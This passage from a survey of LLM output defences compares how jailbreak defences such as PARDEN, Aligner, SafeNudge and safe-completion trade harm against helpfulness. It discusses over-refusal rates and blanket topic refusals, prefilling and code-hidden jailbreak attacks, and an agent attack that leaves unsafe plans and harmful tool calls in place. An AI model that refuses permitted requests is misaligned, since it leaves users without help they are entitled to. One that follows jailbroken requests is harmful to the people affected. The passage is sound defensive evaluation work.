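| PARDEN | 2.5% | 5.3% | 17.6% | 38.8% | 123.3 |
| SafeProbing | 2.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 74.6% | 15.5 |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 14.2 |

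PARDEN prompts the model to repeat its own draft and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of a jailbreak. SafeProbing checks the policy model for signs of harm as the model writes, and switches to a fixed refusal if it finds any. Prompt Guard behaved exactly like the baseline that refuses everything.

Aligner's results are the strangest in the table. With the corrector on, the harm rate on plain requests rose from 2.51% to 23.81%, but attack success on jailbreaks fell from 34% to about 4%. Mia and colleagues don't explain why. Missing data can't account for the rise. The percentages imply that 45 of 189 answers were harmful and 11 prompts had no verdict. Even if all 11 were safe, the rate would be 22.5%.

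Another possible explanation is that plain requests leave more safe drafts to damage. Suppose a share $a$ of the drafts are harmful, and Aligner repairs a share $f$ of those and makes a share $b$ of the safe drafts harmful. The final harm rate is then

$$H = a(1 - f) + (1 - a)\,b$$

For plain requests, $a = 0.0251$ and $H = 0.2381$, so $b$ must be at least 22%, even if Aligner repaired none of the harmful drafts. For jailbreaks, $a = 0.34$ and $H = 0.0422$, so $b$ can't exceed 6.4%, even if Aligner repaired every harmful draft. Aligner must therefore have damaged safe drafts at more than three times the rate on plain requests as on jailbreaks, so the number of safe drafts isn't the whole explanation.

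One plausible reason is that Aligner answered the plain requests itself. Llama 3.1 had refused nearly all of them, and Aligner learned from corrections that were meant to be helpful as well as harmless. A small corrector can easily understand a short, direct question, but may be unable to answer a request hidden in a long jailbreak. Aligner also seems to have done more than edit, because average use rose from 298 tokens per request to 2,074, far more than copying a draft with light changes should need.

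However, when Qwen3.5-4B wrote the final answers, Aligner barely changed the harm rate on plain requests (3.67% to 4.08%). The problem must therefore also depend on the policy model's drafts or on how the researchers connected the two models. Reading the altered answers would probably show which. Until then, the result is a good reason to test a corrector on requests that the policy model already refuses, since Aligner's original evaluation compared answers in pairs and didn't report how often a safe refusal became harmful.

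Most of the helpfulness that Aligner lost came from worse answers rather than extra refusals. If helpfulness is $U = (1 - R)q$, where $R$ is the refusal rate and $q$ is the average quality of the other answers, then $q$ fell from about 83% to 54% with Aligner and to 47% with PARDEN. The fall is odd for PARDEN, which only checks drafts, unless the system returned the model's repetition of the draft instead of the original. These estimates are rough because the formula scores every refusal as zero, and partial refusals probably scored higher. Correcting for that would make the fall in quality larger.

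Self-evaluation preserved far more utility, roughly halving attack success with no visible loss. Over-refusal also fell from 20 prompts to 13, but harmful answers to plain requests rose from five to seven. A check that can only block answers should not cause either change, so both probably reflect random variation between runs. Differences of two or three percentage points between defences in this table therefore mean little.

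A defence that refuses harmless requests can still let attacks through. Robust Aligned refused every safe XSTest prompt, but 24% of attacks that hid the request in code still succeeded.

Delays can be much longer under attack. In a separate test, an attack called TRACE targeted the agent's planning. Self-evaluation reduced the share of harmful final answers from 11.5% to zero, but the average response time rose from 122 seconds to 503, and about 94% of the agent's plans were still unsafe. A check on the final answer can't undo a tool call the agent has already made, so the defence could add a long delay and still fail to prevent the harm.

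### Adjusting how readily the system intervenes

A gate limits these losses by leaving unflagged answers alone, and the operator can adjust its threshold to control how many answers the gate flags. *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) tested this idea with SafeNudge. SafeNudge acts while the model is writing, but its threshold works like one for finished drafts.

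A small classifier uses the policy model's internal activity to estimate the probability that the text so far is unsafe. If the estimate passes the threshold $\tau$, the system inserts a sentence, hidden from the user, in which the model apologises for starting an unsafe answer and promises to correct it. The model then continues its answer. The system inserts this sentence at most once per answer.

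Fonseca and colleagues tested SafeNudge on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a prefilling attack, as in the Saffron-1 tests. SafeNudge reduced the share of unsafe answers from 55.4% to 25.0%. On an uncensored version of the same model, the share fell only from 82.7% to 72.3%, probably because the inserted sentence relies on safety training that this version had largely lost.

Normal performance also suffered, with the IFEval score falling from 0.61 to 0.55. That is a loss of nearly a tenth of the original score, though Fonseca and colleagues describe it as about 5%. Time per token rose by about a third, whereas a rival method that checked every candidate token roughly tripled it.

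The classifier flagged most jailbroken answers at thresholds below about 0.8, and few normal answers at thresholds above about 0.2. An operator could therefore choose a value near 0.3 for a children's tutor and one near 0.7 for a tool used by security researchers.

That range is probably narrower in real use. The normal answers came from IFEval, whose tasks include writing a song about childhood summers, and such answers are easy to tell apart from instructions for a crime. The curves also show only how often the classifier flags an answer, not how much worse a flagged answer becomes. To choose the threshold that gives users the best results, an operator would need measurements of harm and helpfulness in the final answers at each setting, including answers to safe questions that sound dangerous.

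### Rewarding help within safety limits

A threshold determines how often the system intervenes, but the loss of helpfulness also depends on what the system does when it intervenes. Yuan and colleagues addressed this second factor with a training method called *safe-completion*, which OpenAI used in GPT-5. Safe-completion isn't an output defence, but it offers the clearest evidence that a system can withhold dangerous details without refusing the whole request.

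A model that learns only when to refuse can answer or refuse the same request depending on its wording. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a technical question about the electrical circuit for igniting a firework, but refused when a slightly different wording made the purpose sound more sinister, although both versions asked for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the figures, but directed the user to the relevant standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

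During training, one reward model scores an answer's safety $s$ and another scores its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response that clearly or severely violates the safety policy has $s = 0$, so it gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal gets little reward because its helpfulness, $h$, is low. But $h$ also counts indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative, so the model can still get a good reward when it can't give the user what they asked for.

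With the invented ratings from the earlier paracetamol example, and safety taken as one minus harm, the product is $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$ for the detailed answer, $0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$ for the careful answer, and zero for the refusal. Unlike with a score that only measures harm, the refusal can't win. But the other two answers tie, so the result still depends on how strictly the judge rates safety. If it rated the detailed answer slightly less safe, the careful answer would come first.

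Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic to compare two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one trained to refuse unsafe requests and the other trained to give safe completions. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on the rest. Among safe answers, its helpfulness scores were slightly higher on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than one point higher on malicious prompts, on a four-point scale. A human evaluation of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour gave similar results. Reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

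The remaining failures also tended to be milder. On 620 prompts about biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The models differ in many ways, so safe-completion may not explain the whole difference.

OpenAI was evaluating its own method. The average helpfulness scores cover only safe answers, so the two versions' averages may cover slightly different prompts. In the controlled comparison, safety also fell a little on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe.

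The method could carry over quite directly to output defences. An operator could use the product as the score in best-of-N or TPO, or tell a reviser to keep whatever help is safe. But Yuan and colleagues tested it only in training, which teaches the model to write such answers. Selection would help little if every draft were either complete instructions or a bare refusal. A search could also over-optimise either score.

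### How to report the trade-off

A single pair of scores for harm and helpfulness can't show whether a defence has a good judge or just a strict threshold. Suppose defence A reduces attack success to 5% and lowers accuracy by ten points, while defence B reduces attack success to 10% and lowers accuracy by one point. B might reach 3% if its operator tightened the threshold until it also lost ten points. Researchers should therefore run each defence at several settings and plot harm against helpfulness, so that they can compare defences at the same level of helpfulness.

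They should also set a minimum for nominal performance before they see the test results. If $H(\tau)$ is the attack success rate at threshold $\tau$, $Q_k(\tau)$ is the performance on task $k$, and $Q_k^0$ is the undefended model's performance on that task, the aim is to

$$\text{minimise } H(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q_k(\tau) \ge Q_k^0 - \delta_k \ \text{ for every task } k$$

where $\delta_k$ is the largest loss that the operator will accept. Similar limits can apply to over-refusal and delay. Anthropic's researchers followed a version of this rule when they set the thresholds of their first classifiers.

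Each task needs its own limit on lost helpfulness because an average can hide a severe loss on one task. Zhang and colleagues report five accuracy scores for Llama-3.1-8B. With Llama Guard, the average of these scores fell by about 12 points, while the health score fell by 38.

Limits on lost helpfulness also have to be large enough for the test to detect. With 250 safe prompts and a refusal rate of 8%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way. Reducing that margin to half a point would take roughly 11,000 prompts. Using the same prompts with and without the defence helps because researchers can see which answers changed, but 250 prompts are still too few to rule out a small loss.

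Finally, a judge that takes no part in the defence should measure helpfulness as well as harm.

The results from Mia and colleagues show how much difference such a rule can make. Suppose an operator allows over-refusal to rise by at most two percentage points, utility to fall by at most two, and response time to rise by at most a quarter. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only four of the 16 defences qualify:

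| Defence | Attack success, jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| SafeProbing | 5.1% |
| SafeDecoding | 17.6% |
| Self-evaluation | 17.8% |
| ICD, which adds examples of refusals to the prompt | 20.2% |

SafeProbing ranks first by a wide margin. Mia and colleagues' own overall score, which combines safety, utility and efficiency, instead ranks self-evaluation first and no defence second. That score measures safety only with XSTest, so stopping jailbreaks doesn't raise a defence's score.

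This example breaks the rule in one respect, because the limits were set after the results were known. Each defence also has only one setting, and the attacks were not adapted to individual defences. SafeProbing would fail the same limits on Qwen3.5-4B, where over-refusal rose from 2.4% to 7.6% and response time nearly doubled. It also needs access to the policy model's internals. Self-evaluation is the only qualifying method that checks a finished answer, and it still let through more than one jailbreak in six. Aligner and PARDEN stopped far more jailbreaks, but both fail every limit on ordinary users' losses.

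### When a large loss is worth accepting

A fixed limit on lost helpfulness would be a mistake if it applied equally to every kind of harm. Let $c_M$ be the harm prevented by stopping a harmful answer, and $c_F$ the loss from spoiling a harmless one. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being harmful, intervening is worthwhile when

$$p\,c_M > (1 - p)\,c_F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

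If a rude joke is twice as bad as a spoiled answer, the system should intervene only when $p$ is above one third. If the answer could help someone kill a large number of people, stopping it might be worth 100,000 spoiled answers, in which case the system should intervene when $p$ is above about 0.001%.

In the earlier example of 100,000 answers, blocking all the flagged ones would be worthwhile if stopping one harmful answer was worth more than keeping about 21 harmless ones.

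For the most severe harms, this reasoning can even support refusing a whole topic. Suppose 1% of the answers on a narrow subject, such as making a particular pathogen more contagious, would be seriously harmful. To keep harmful answers below 0.001% of those released, a judge could miss no more than about one harmful answer in 1,000. In the test by Eiras and colleagues, the best open judge missed one in 50, even when the answers had not been altered. If no available judge is accurate enough, blocking every answer is better than relying on a judge, even though 99% of the people who ask will have had a good reason.

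Zhang and colleagues say that very cautious methods such as Self-Defend may be justified where stopping attacks matters more than answering every safe request. But most of the helpfulness Mistral lost with Self-Defend was on tasks unrelated to severe harm, such as solving school mathematics problems. A large loss is much easier to justify if it is confined to the dangerous topic, as with Anthropic's weapons classifiers.

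A defence must also prevent enough harm to justify the loss of helpfulness. Refusing a question prevents little harm if the answer is in any library, or if an attacker can get past the defence in a few attempts while ordinary users can't. Operators therefore need evidence from adaptive attacks before they accept a large loss, and Zhang and colleagues' tests with plain unsafe prompts don't provide it.

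Refusals can cause serious harm, as in the paracetamol example, and $c_F$ should include that harm. Zhang and colleagues point out that broad refusals on medical, legal and mental-health questions do the most harm to people who have nowhere else to ask.

Even in a severe category, a large loss of helpfulness may be avoidable. On the biological-risk prompts, the safe-completion version of OpenAI's test model was about as safe as the refusal-trained version and scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness. An operator should therefore compare a blanket refusal with an answer that omits the dangerous details, and refuse only if the partial answer adds too much risk.
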